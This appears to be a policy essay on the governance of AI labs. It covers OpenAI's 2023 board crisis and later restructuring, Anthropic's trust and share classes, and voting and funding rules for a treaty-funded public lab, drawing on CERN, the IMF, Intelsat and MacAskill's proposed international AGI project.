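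When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months, though a failed takeover bid also hurt the shares. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors by giving the Israeli company permanent rights. It could do this because it owned the assets, even though the directors had authority over the mission. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business.

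### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a non-profit. When donations fell short, it set up a company that could take investors' money in return for capped profits. The non-profit's board kept final authority over that company. The board had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, and no investor could dismiss its members.

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Fan and Nguyen recount that Greg Brockman, the board's chair and OpenAI's president, was not at the meeting. He lost the chair and resigned as president the same day. By his account, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only manager who knew of the plan beforehand. She became interim chief executive.

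By Saturday investors and employees were pressing the board to bring Altman and Brockman back, and sources told reporters that the board wanted them to return. On Sunday it instead appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab inside Microsoft. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed.

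Altman and Brockman returned on 22 November. The new board consisted of former Twitter chair Bret Taylor, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, the only one of the four who kept his seat.

Nobody who forced this reversal had a vote. The staff held what TIME described as valuable equity in a company worth more than $80 billion, and the crisis put that value at risk. Microsoft had the computers OpenAI ran on and rights to its technology. The six hundred researchers would have struggled to start again without computers, and Microsoft could not easily have hired that many researchers in a weekend on its own. Together they could rebuild most of OpenAI elsewhere, which would have left the board with little to govern.

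The board's mistakes also played a part. It gave the public almost no evidence for its decision, had no permanent successor ready, and had evidently not prepared the staff. If it had done these things, it might have kept more of its staff. But a board can prepare only so much, because asking its largest supplier for support before dismissing a chief executive gives that supplier a say in the decision.

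A single reversal would not count as capture, but this one also removed three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, so it changed later decisions as well. Fried told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". They had thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI, but he stayed and several leading safety researchers left. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI became less safe as a result, because nobody knows what a weakened OpenAI, or a Microsoft lab under Altman, would have done.

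### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, although it received only about 26% of the shares. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47% or so. The Foundation also received a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

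That stake gives the Foundation a conflict of interest as an overseer. It was worth about $130 billion at the time, and the Foundation's charitable grants depend on its value, so delaying a profitable model would cost the Foundation money too.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the change. They agreed not to oppose it if OpenAI met certain conditions. The Foundation must keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk and can stop a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

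The conditions also bar the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, from sitting on the company's board, but allow him to attend its meetings as an observer. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least one more director who was not on the company's board. OpenAI must also tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance, and it promised California that it would stay in the state.

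Under these conditions, an outside official with legal powers has a reason to object if the company weakens the Foundation. This is an important improvement on 2023, when the board had no such ally. But the two boards still overlap almost completely, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be supervising themselves. Fried considers the directors hardly more constrained than their predecessors. According to Gioino, Altman selected the current board, although D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, was still a director after the restructuring.

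The structure has since survived a court challenge. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Elon Musk, an early backer who had sued OpenAI, after former directors testified that Altman had misled them. Fried expects the next pressure to come from the stock market. He said in June 2026 that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure keeps investors from paying a reasonable price for its shares. They would then have to decide, as the board did in 2023, whether to hold to a rule when the company says it needs the money. Unlike the board, they would not lose their jobs if OpenAI's staff walked out, but California's attorney general would have to explain the lost tax revenue.

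### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, set up a trust with narrower powers in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove directors. At first it could choose one of the five directors, and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this number was to rise to three as time passed or the company reached certain milestones.

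Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
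| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (a single share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors and decides most other shareholder questions. The trust elects the other four. Adding up the percentages would be misleading, because the trust has no part in the general vote and the founders have no part in electing the trust's directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) mentions an additional approval requirement for one of the trust's four seats. Depending on who has to approve, the trust may be able to choose only three directors freely, which is not a majority.

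The founders' control does not shrink if they sell or give away their shares, or if Anthropic issues more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their equity and would keep a say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98%. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so the ordinary shareholders decide.

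The founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, explains that the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms. Someone who bought most of the voting shares would then have to win several annual elections to replace the directors whom shareholders elect.

A public lab could not simply copy this end condition. People eventually retire or die, but states rarely cease to exist, so special rights that lasted until most founding members had left might never end. The lab would need to end those rights on a fixed date instead.

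The trust, by contrast, has no expiry date. Anthropic's executives chose the first five trustees, and the trustees now appoint one another by majority vote for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Annual renewal makes it easy to remove a trustee who does no work, but it also lets three trustees drop a colleague who keeps disagreeing with them. The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they make appointments. Its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The advance notice gives management time to lobby, though not a veto.

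Anthropic (2026) says the trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity. That rule covers their current finances but not jobs they may take later. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, but a public lab could reasonably make its trustees wait two or three years before joining its staff.

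Vacancies can also weaken a trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in October 2026 that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. By not filling the seat, the trust had lost its majority, since it had elected only three of the six remaining directors and shareholders had elected the other three. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive normally broke ties.

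The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), but they get advance notice of some major steps, which under the October charter include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The directors they elect also owe legal duties to shareholders. According to TIME, this was one reason Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, was confident that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic. It is also a reason to expect less from the trust, because directors who could never act as OpenAI's did are a weaker check on a chief executive. The law does not force the directors to put safety first. Israel said in 2024 that the company's legal form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue over the mission.

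### Who could overrule the trust

The main criticism of the trust has been that shareholders could abolish it. Anthropic disclosed that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and called this a failsafe in case the design proved faulty. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked AI companies' safety commitments, objected that Anthropic had published neither the percentages required nor the trust agreement. A few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares. Even without a vote, trustees might avoid upsetting investors who could remove their powers.

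Israel replied that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares and so would not count toward the supermajority. This answered the point about those two companies, but Israel did not say how many of the other shareholders would make up a supermajority or why the percentages had to stay secret.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed four days before the filing. loops found no override in the charter in force in early October 2026. That charter let shareholders convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one only if the trust agreed, so any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have restricted whom the trust could appoint.

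The filing settles part of the dispute by confirming that Amazon's and Google's shares have no votes except where the law requires them. Zinner puts their stakes after the listing at 14.6% and 13.4%. Contracts may still give them influence. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The filing also warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any shareholder vote. As long as the founders' share exists, outside investors cannot win a general vote against the founders, let alone reach a supermajority.

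Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can still overrule the trust if they act together. If this reading is right, AI Lab Watch was correct that others could overrule the trustees but wrong about which group, and the trust now protects Anthropic's mission fairly well against investors but much less against its founders. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, which could take decades.

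Fried had praised the old supermajority rule as a "kill switch" that would stop trustees from going too far. His argument is stronger when investors have that power than when founders do. Investors would use it if the trustees wasted their money, but founders who run the company could use it against trustees who were trying to restrain them, and preventing that is a large part of the trust's purpose. The employees' role makes such abuse harder because the founders would have to persuade the staff first. This may not be much of an obstacle, since OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023.

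A frontier AI company can raise very large sums while an outside body appoints most of its board, and investors seem not to mind. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale alongside it, according to Zinner. But Anthropic was selling from a strong position, since Mowshowitz counted $131 billion already on hand before the sale. The trust has never had to defend an unpopular decision while the company was running out of money.

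### Whether a public lab's board could hold out

OpenAI's board lost because the staff and the computing power could move to one rival at once, and customers would probably have followed. Competition puts pressure on a non-profit lab even without a crisis. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that profit-seeking rivals can offer engineers more pay and faster progress, and that a non-profit lab can usually respond only by becoming more like them.

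Suppose a lab with seven member states has its own data centre, five years of treaty funding and a trust that appoints the board. On a Friday the board dismisses the chief executive for hiding a failed safety test. By Monday a large cloud company has offered jobs to all 700 employees, and most of them have threatened to accept.

If the staff left for a cloud company, the lab would keep its funding, because the treaty obliges the member states to contribute whoever runs it. The computers would stay with the lab, and so would the model weights, provided that it had never given an investor the kind of licence OpenAI gave Microsoft. Customers could leave, but many would be ministries and hospitals in the member states, which cannot replace their systems within days. The cloud company would gain the staff and what they remembered, but would have to train a new model before it had anything to sell,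 which might take months.

A board with five years of funding could wait to see how many employees actually left. OpenAI's directors had to decide within days whether their employees' threat to leave was real, while the company's value fell. Signing a letter is easy, and some of those who signed might stay once they had seen the failed test. Employees would also have less to lose from a long dispute, because a public lab would probably not pay them in shares.

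But the absence of shares is also a weakness. Equity that pays out over four years gives employees a reason to stay, and a public lab that pays civil-service salaries has little to offer in its place. Treaty funding and a data centre are of little use without people who can train the models.

Employment contracts can slow a mass departure. A three-month notice period would have made Microsoft's offer much less immediate. German law also allows an employer to bar former staff from working for a competitor for up to two years if it pays them at least half their former salary. For 300 researchers earning €300,000 each, this would cost at least €45 million a year. That is more than a quarter of EFAI's private funding, but less than 1% of the budget of a lab that spends €480 million a month. California does not enforce such bans, so they would do little to stop someone who moved there. The bans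 also cannot make anyone keep working for the lab, but they make a rival's offer less attractive, which may be enough to keep a staff protest from turning into a mass departure.

The advantage of owning computers could also be temporary. A lab can own the few thousand processors it uses to study new architectures. If it later had to rent a hundred thousand from a cloud company, that company could offer the lab's staff both jobs and machines, much as Microsoft could in 2023.

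A treaty-funded lab would also face pressure from member governments, which OpenAI did not. One of them might support a dismissed chief executive, especially if it had promised its voters a national success in AI. That government could not outvote the trustees, but it could offer the staff jobs at a new national institute nearby, with the same salaries and faster visas. If it also hosted the lab's data centre, it might be able to offer them the same computers.

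## Voting rules among member states

A trust can keep governments out of a lab's daily work, but the member states still have to decide some matters themselves, such as the budget, the admission of new members and changes to the charter. The states that pay the most will want the most votes, and smaller states will want protection against being outvoted every time.

Raising the majority required for a decision makes it rarer for member states to exploit one another, but it also slows decisions. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes this trade-off using two terms from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes. A state bears "exploitation costs" when the others outvote it. All members bear "decision costs", which are the time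 and concessions needed to reach agreement.

### One vote per state and its corrections

If each of EFAI's seven countries had one vote, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland could pass a budget against Germany, France and Italy, although the four have only about 22% of the seven countries' population. Equal voting protects small members from rich ones, but it can make the rich ones pay for budgets they voted against.

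Each member state has one vote in the CERN Council, although outside observers pushed for weighted voting when CERN began. CERN's *Council rules of procedure* let each state send one or two delegates, who share its vote, and let any five states call an extraordinary session. Appointments require a simple majority of the states that vote, not counting abstentions (CERN, 2007). CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* requires the approval of two-thirds of all member states to move the organisation's seat from Geneva. In a council of 24, nine states could therefore appoint a chair if eight voted against and seven abstained. Moving the seat would take 16 votes, so a state's absence would have the same effect as a vote against.

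CERN's large contributors obtained more weight in budget votes. Under a CERN resolution, the states in favour of a Finance Committee recommendation on the annual budget must also together pay two-thirds of all contributions. In 2022 Germany paid 20.3%, Britain 14.2% and France 13.4%. On those figures, Germany could have blocked a budget recommendation with either Britain or France but not alone, and Britain and France could not have blocked one by themselves.

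A double majority requires a proposal to pass both a count of member states, which protects small states, and a count by population or financial contributions, which protects large ones. The Council of the EU normally needs the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. At least four states must vote against a proposal to block it on population grounds, so the three largest cannot do so alone.

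If a seven-member lab copied this rule exactly, the population test would never decide anything. The four states needed to block a proposal would leave at most three in support, so the proposal would already have failed the count of states. EFAI would need a lower minimum for a blocking group, such as three states.

Consensus goes further and lets a decision pass only if no member formally objects. This gives even a small state such as Luxembourg a veto, though the other members are likely to resent it if it objects alone. The CERN Council tries to reach consensus before it votes. However, Forethought cites a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations, who rated organisations with consensus rules as worse at solving problems. These ratings are only opinions, and organisations with harder problems may be the ones that insist on consensus.

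A supermajority rule, such as two-thirds or 85%, requires more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. It protects a minority against new decisions, but it also protects whatever happens when the members decide nothing. Suppose a lab's charter requires two-thirds of the votes on any question about releasing a model. If a model can't be released until the members approve it, a cautious minority can block the release. If the director may release it unless the members object, a minority that wants the release can prevent the others from stopping it.

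### Votes in proportion to money

Weighted voting reassures the states that pay. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic trouble, gives each member votes mostly according to its quota, which also determines how much the member pays in. A formula guides the quotas, using the size of each economy, its openness to trade and a few other measures. Basic votes, which the members share equally, make up about 5% of the total.

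Changes to the IMF's charter or quotas need 85% of all votes. The United States, with about 16.5%, is the only country that can block such a change alone. EFAI's seven countries together hold nearly 16% and could also block one, but they would have to agree among themselves each time.

In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that would shift votes toward China and other emerging economies. It could not take effect until the US Congress agreed, which took five years. In 1978, when the American share of the votes was slipping below 20%, the members had raised the threshold for charter amendments from 80% to 85% to preserve the American veto.

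The IMF's executive board seeks consensus and rarely holds formal votes. Voting weights still matter, because the directors know who would win a vote.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys and runs Europe's public supercomputers, ties votes to money more directly. Its 2021 founding regulation gives the EU, represented by the Commission, half of the votes. For supercomputer purchases, the participating states divide the other half in proportion to their contributions, and a decision needs 75% of all votes. The Commission can therefore block any purchase, but it needs the support of states holding at least half of the states' votes to approve one. Companies can be members of EuroHPC, but they have no votes on its governing board.

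Weighting votes by financial contribution encourages states to pay more, which is useful when computers are expensive, but by design it also gives larger contributors more control. A lab that sold non-voting shares to investors and weighted votes to governments would let governments buy influence that it denied to investors.

### How much power a vote carries

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, hold 45, 25, 20 and 10 votes, and a decision needs 51. The Banzhaf index counts the cases in which a state's votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one, and gives each state's share of the total. A's share is one half, and B, C and D have one sixth each, so by this measure D has as much power as B with fewer than half the votes.

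| State | Votes | Index at a threshold of 51 | Index at a threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 25 | 16.7% | 30% |
| C | 20 | 16.7% | 10% |
| D | 10 | 16.7% | 10% |

With a threshold of 51 votes, A wins with any one partner, and B, C and D can win together with 55. A is decisive in six cases: AB, AC, AD, ABC, ABD and ACD. Each of the other states is decisive in two, once as A's only partner and once as part of BCD. A therefore has half of the 12 cases and each of the others has a sixth, so D has as much power as B despite having less than half as many votes.

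At a quota of 70, B, C and D cannot win together, so A has a veto. Only five coalitions win: AB, ABC, ABD, ACD and ABCD. A is decisive in all of them, B in three, and C and D only in ACD. D's index falls from 16.7% to 10%, even though people often recommend supermajorities to protect small members.

A's index is 50% in both columns, even though what A can do changes. At the lower threshold, seven of the 15 possible coalitions win with A and one wins without it. At the higher threshold, A can block any proposal but has more difficulty passing one.

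A member's power can differ greatly from its share of the votes. In ITER, the international fusion project, Europe has 45.6% of the votes and each of the other six members has about 9.1%. If a simple majority decided everything, Europe would need only one partner to win, while the other six could win without Europe only if they all agreed. Europe's share of voting power, as measured by the Banzhaf index, would then be about 84%. Europe has much less power than that in practice because ITER requires unanimity on many important questions, including the budget.

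The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but in practice some are more likely than others. If C and D rented their computers from A, for example, they would rarely join B against it. The calculation is most useful before anyone signs the charter, when it can show that a member would be paying for votes that will never change a result.

### The largest share that cannot block

A member can block a decision alone when the other members' votes fall short of the threshold. If the member has *v* of the *T* total votes and the threshold is *q*, this happens when *T* − *v* < *q*, or equivalently when *v* > *T* − *q*. To prevent any single member from having a veto, the charter must therefore cap each member's votes at *T* − *q*.

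If a decision needs 70 of 100 votes, a member can hold at most 30 without being able to block it alone. At the IMF's 85% threshold, the cap would be 15%, slightly below the United States' share of IMF votes. A lab with high thresholds and no single-member vetoes must therefore give its largest contributor a share of votes far below its share of funding.

The effect of a cap also depends on what happens to the votes above it. In the four-state example, A has 15 too many. If the charter gives five of them to each of the other states, the total stays at 100 and A loses its veto. If the charter cancels them, the total falls to 85. Seventy per cent of that is 59.5, and the other three states have only 55, so A keeps its veto with 30 votes. It would lose the veto only if its votes were cut to 23 or fewer. Even if the votes are transferred, leaving the states with 30, 30, 25 and 15, any two states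 can block a decision together.

A cap limits the largest member's votes but does not determine how to divide votes among the rest. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed making each state's voting power proportional to the square root of its population. The chance that one citizen decides a national vote is inversely proportional to the square root of the country's population. In a country with four times the population, each citizen has half the chance, so the government needs twice the voting power to give citizens of both countries the same influence.

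Germany has roughly 120 times as many people as Luxembourg. Under square-root weights it would have about 11 times as many votes, and its share among EFAI's seven countries would fall from about 31% to 24%. Poland campaigned for such weights in the EU in 2007 and lost. Penrose's calculation assumes that citizens decide independently, which is doubtful when they share newspapers and parties. It also leaves out financial contributions, so a state that covered half of a lab's budget would have little reason to accept the weights.

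### Intelsat, from an American majority to privatisation

Intelsat built the first global communications satellite system, and its members changed its voting rules as American dominance faded. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build the system alone in the early 1960s, but it needed other countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. The US government also wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union and a network that would serve poor countries as well, which the telephone company AT&T was unlikely to build.

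The Americans chose to negotiate with a small group of allies because they expected poor countries in the United Nations to demand one vote per state. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement.

Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. They counted calls between the American mainland and Hawaii, which helped the United States. Forethought reports an initial US share of 60.1% and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent. Newcomers could receive up to 17% of the votes, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion, which would have reduced 60.1% to 49.9%. The more commonly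 cited initial share of 61% would have fallen to 50.6%, preserving a majority.

A simple majority decided ordinary questions, so the United States could settle them alone. The *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964, Philippine Supreme Court E-Library copy) lists 14 exceptions, including budgets, contracts, launches and the type of satellite. These needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member, the United States, held. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5, so the United States needed some European support.

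If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 for decisions on the type of satellite and on certain budgets, contracts and launches. The three non-European allies could then supply exactly enough votes if all three agreed, and the negotiators evidently set the margin with this in mind. But as new members joined and the founders' shares shrank, the three allies' combined votes would have fallen below 8.5.

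COMSAT, the private company that the US government had created to represent the United States, also managed the whole system. The United States had a majority on the governing committee, and an American company prepared the committee's decisions. In exchange, the allies received satellite service, a share of the returns, free access to inventions and technical data, a promise to renegotiate, and, when their companies' bids were competitive, contracts roughly in proportion to their investment.

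The treaty set January 1970 as the target date for permanent arrangements but kept the interim rules in force until new ones replaced them. The new agreement took effect only in February 1973, so the American majority lasted three years longer than planned.

The permanent agreement changed the balance considerably. It created an Assembly of Parties and a Meeting of Signatories, each with one vote per state, above a Board of Governors with weighted votes. The treaty limited any governor to 40% of the board's votes and divided any excess equally among the others, according to the text on the website of JAXA, the Japanese space agency. It also moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat's own staff, a transition that lasted until 1979.

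A 40% share would normally give a veto under a two-thirds rule, since it exceeds one-third. The treaty avoided this with a second way to pass a decision. The board could act with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes those three held. To block a decision, the United States, the largest user, therefore needed three other governors to withhold their support.

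Smaller members also gained seats. Five or more countries from the same region could share a governor even if their combined investment was tiny, with at most five such seats. On procedural questions each governor had one vote. The chair decided whether a question was procedural, but two-thirds of the governors, with one vote each, could overrule the chair, so a dominant member could not gain power by relabelling an important question as a routine one.

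Because votes followed use, the American share kept falling as other countries used more capacity. Katkin (2005), in *Communication Breakdown?*, reports that by 1999 it was 22%, matching the country's share of traffic, investment and ownership. Members don't have to fight over every adjustment when the formula updates itself. Such a formula suits satellites well because minutes of telephone traffic are easy to count. An AI lab could measure computing time, but members could then gain votes by running models on trivial tasks.

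The voting rules worked less well once the United States wanted competition. In January 1985 every Intelsat member except the United States supported a resolution urging members not to help set up separate satellite systems between America and Europe. The American regulator soon authorised one anyway, and the American company PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. The treaty allowed the Assembly to object to rival systems that would cause Intelsat significant economic harm, but the Assembly never did so, and Katkin doubts that it could have enforced an objection.

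By the 1990s Intelsat was losing business to private satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables. Its managers complained of slow multilateral decisions, and its competitors complained of its tax exemptions and legal immunity. The United States led the campaign to privatise Intelsat, and the Assembly resolved to do so in 1999. Congress then passed a law setting detailed conditions for the privatisation, which Intelsat had to meet to get licences to serve the American market.

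Intelsat transferred its satellites to a company in Bermuda in July 2001. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004), a report from the US Congress's audit office, records that the members' telecommunications companies received shares in proportion to their investments. COMSAT held 21.8%, and the next largest owner held 5.4%. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure the company kept serving poor and remote countries. Private investors bought the company in 2005 for $5 billion.

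By the time Intelsat privatised, its American members held only 22% of the vote on the board, and many other members also favoured privatisation, so the change was not simply capture. But Congress could dictate many of the terms because Intelsat needed the American market, which gave the United States more influence than its share of the vote.

### MacAskill's design for an international AGI project

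In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill proposes that governments jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a project modelled on Intelsat. His definition of AGI is stricter than Bostrom's and requires that it do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's permission to train frontier models outside it.

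Votes would follow equity:

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries that agree not to compete | 10% | Unclear |
| Later members and private buyers | 23% | Countries only |

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would have alone. Its Banzhaf index on these decisions would be 100%, and every other member's would be zero. Major decisions include releasing model weights, deploying a model and setting the basic values that developers train into it. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

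Much of the protection against capture comes from the founders' condition, which requires six of the nine founders to agree. The United States would therefore need five partners to pass a decision, and any four founders could block one, however little equity they had. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

Without it, the non-voting equity could let the United States take every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. If companies bought the entire 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, which is just over two-thirds. If the 10% for countries that agree not to compete also carried no votes, the American share would be 77.6%. The treaty could avoid the problem by measuring two-thirds against all equity, including non-voting equity. The United States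 would then need the support of almost all the other founders or some later members.

MacAskill's list of major decisions omits budgets, which Intelsat's list of 14 covered, and the appointment of the project's managers, so the United States could settle both alone. The draft also has no rule for deciding whether a question is major. If a simple majority decided, the United States could classify a disputed question as ordinary and then settle it alone.

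MacAskill adds physical limits on American power. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, all founders would have access to kill switches, and the model weights would stay encrypted unless two-thirds of the founders agreed to unlock them. He concedes that the US government might reject the kill switches. He calls the whole proposal unfinished, and he says in a footnote to the version on the forum LessWrong that he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

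One reader objected that the plan amounted to a permanent world dictatorship by the five English-speaking founders, because they would hold 67% of the votes. In fact, all nine founders together would hold that share. A narrower version of the objection is still valid, because a single country would have a majority on ordinary questions, and neither China nor most of the world's population could outvote it.

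### How much power a leading state needs

MacAskill gives the United States 52% because he thinks it would not join with less. It leads in AI and could continue alone or leave the work to its companies. He wants to avoid any one country controlling superintelligence, but thinks a project with some checks on American power would be better than no project.

Some historical cases support this. The United States insisted on weighted votes in Intelsat, and it never joined the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining and doesn't weight votes. Forethought blames the voting rules, although American senators have had other objections too. Smaller rich countries seem more willing to accept a small share of the votes. Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 3% and 1%. The United States accepted 9.1% of the votes in ITER, but it pays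 only 9.1% of the costs and has no commanding lead in fusion.

The argument justifies giving a leading state a veto better than it justifies giving it a majority. Such a state has good reason to fear decisions that would damage its security or hand its technology to others. Under a two-thirds rule, it could block them with 34% of the votes. The other 18 percentage points it has in MacAskill's design add no further protection, but let it take ordinary decisions against the wishes of every other member. He defends this partly because it allows faster decisions, which is a fair point for an organisation that may have to react within days, but a director with delegated powers could also act quickly.

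The United States might still refuse an arrangement that gave it only a veto, because outside the project it would not need anyone's consent. Whether it accepted would depend on what the allies could offer. When Intelsat was negotiated in 1964, the Europeans had no satellites to withhold. Today the Netherlands makes chip-making machines that American companies cannot replace, and Japan, Germany and South Korea are also important suppliers to the chip industry. If these countries negotiated together, they could probably demand more than Intelsat's first European members did, though the talks might take longer.

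A veto could also let one country prevent the project from stopping a risky training run. The charter would therefore have to require each run to end on a fixed date unless the members renewed it, so that no country could use a veto to prolong a run.

Timing is a bigger problem for the comparison with Intelsat. The Americans gave up their majority after nine years partly because they expected their technical lead to shrink and cared most about the early choices. Forethought acknowledges that a growing lead would make such a trade less attractive. MacAskill's draft calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the dominant member might have much more power than when it signed, and it could keep the interim terms by rejecting every replacement. A firmer treaty would state the fallback in advance, such as a 30% cap that takes effect at the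 deadline if members have not agreed on anything else.

EFAI's members do not have to make this bargain, since none of them has a lead in AI that the others need, but they could still create a dominant group by accident. If votes were proportional to the size of their economies, Germany would have roughly 36% and could veto anything that needed two-thirds. Germany and France together would have about 61%, enough to decide anything that needed a simple majority. Capping each country at one-third of the votes would remove the German veto but leave the pair with a majority. Also requiring the support of four of the seven states would force the pair to find two more partners.

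## How contributions and the threat to leave give states influence

A voting rule can stop Germany and France from deciding everything by themselves, but it does not require either of them to keep paying. The other members always have to consider what would happen to the lab if a large funder left.

### What one large funder can do

Suppose a lab has 20 member states with one vote each and spends €3 billion a year. One state pays 40% of that, or €1.2 billion, and the other 19 pay about €95 million each on average. The large funder has 5% of the votes and can be outvoted on every ballot, but if it leaves, the lab loses €100 million a month. Reserves of €600 million would cover the gap for six months. After that, the remaining states would each have to pay about €158 million a year, two-thirds more than before, and many parliaments could not approve that increase within six months.

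The funder hardly needs to make the threat openly, because its delegate can just mention that next year's payment is under review. The same remark from a small member would have much less effect, because the others could replace its €95 million by paying about 3% more each. The large funder's threat is strongest if that funder has a national lab or could buy similar models elsewhere.

After a member gives notice, a lab can maintain its budget for *n* + 12*R*/(*sB*) months, where *n* is the number of months the member keeps paying after giving notice, *R* is the reserves, *s* is the member's share of the budget and *B* is the yearly budget. In the table, the other members make up whatever a cap prevents the large funder from paying.

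| Arrangement | Monthly gap after payments stop | Months until reserves run out |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | €100 million | 6 |
| 12 months' notice, with full payment | €100 million | 18 |
| 12 months' notice, but payments stop at once | €100 million | 6 |
| 20% cap on any member's share | €50 million | 12 |
| Reserves of €1.2 billion | €100 million | 12 |
| Paid notice, 20% cap and €1.2 billion of reserves | €50 million | 36 |

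A notice period is the easiest of these safeguards to adopt, but it gives no protection if the departing state stops paying on the first day. A cap on each state's share works even if a state breaks its promises. It also makes a departing state's contribution easier to replace, since the others would have to pay 25% more instead of 67%. The difficulty is getting them to pay more when the cap is introduced. If they kept to their original €1.8 billion, a 20% cap would shrink the budget to €2.25 billion.

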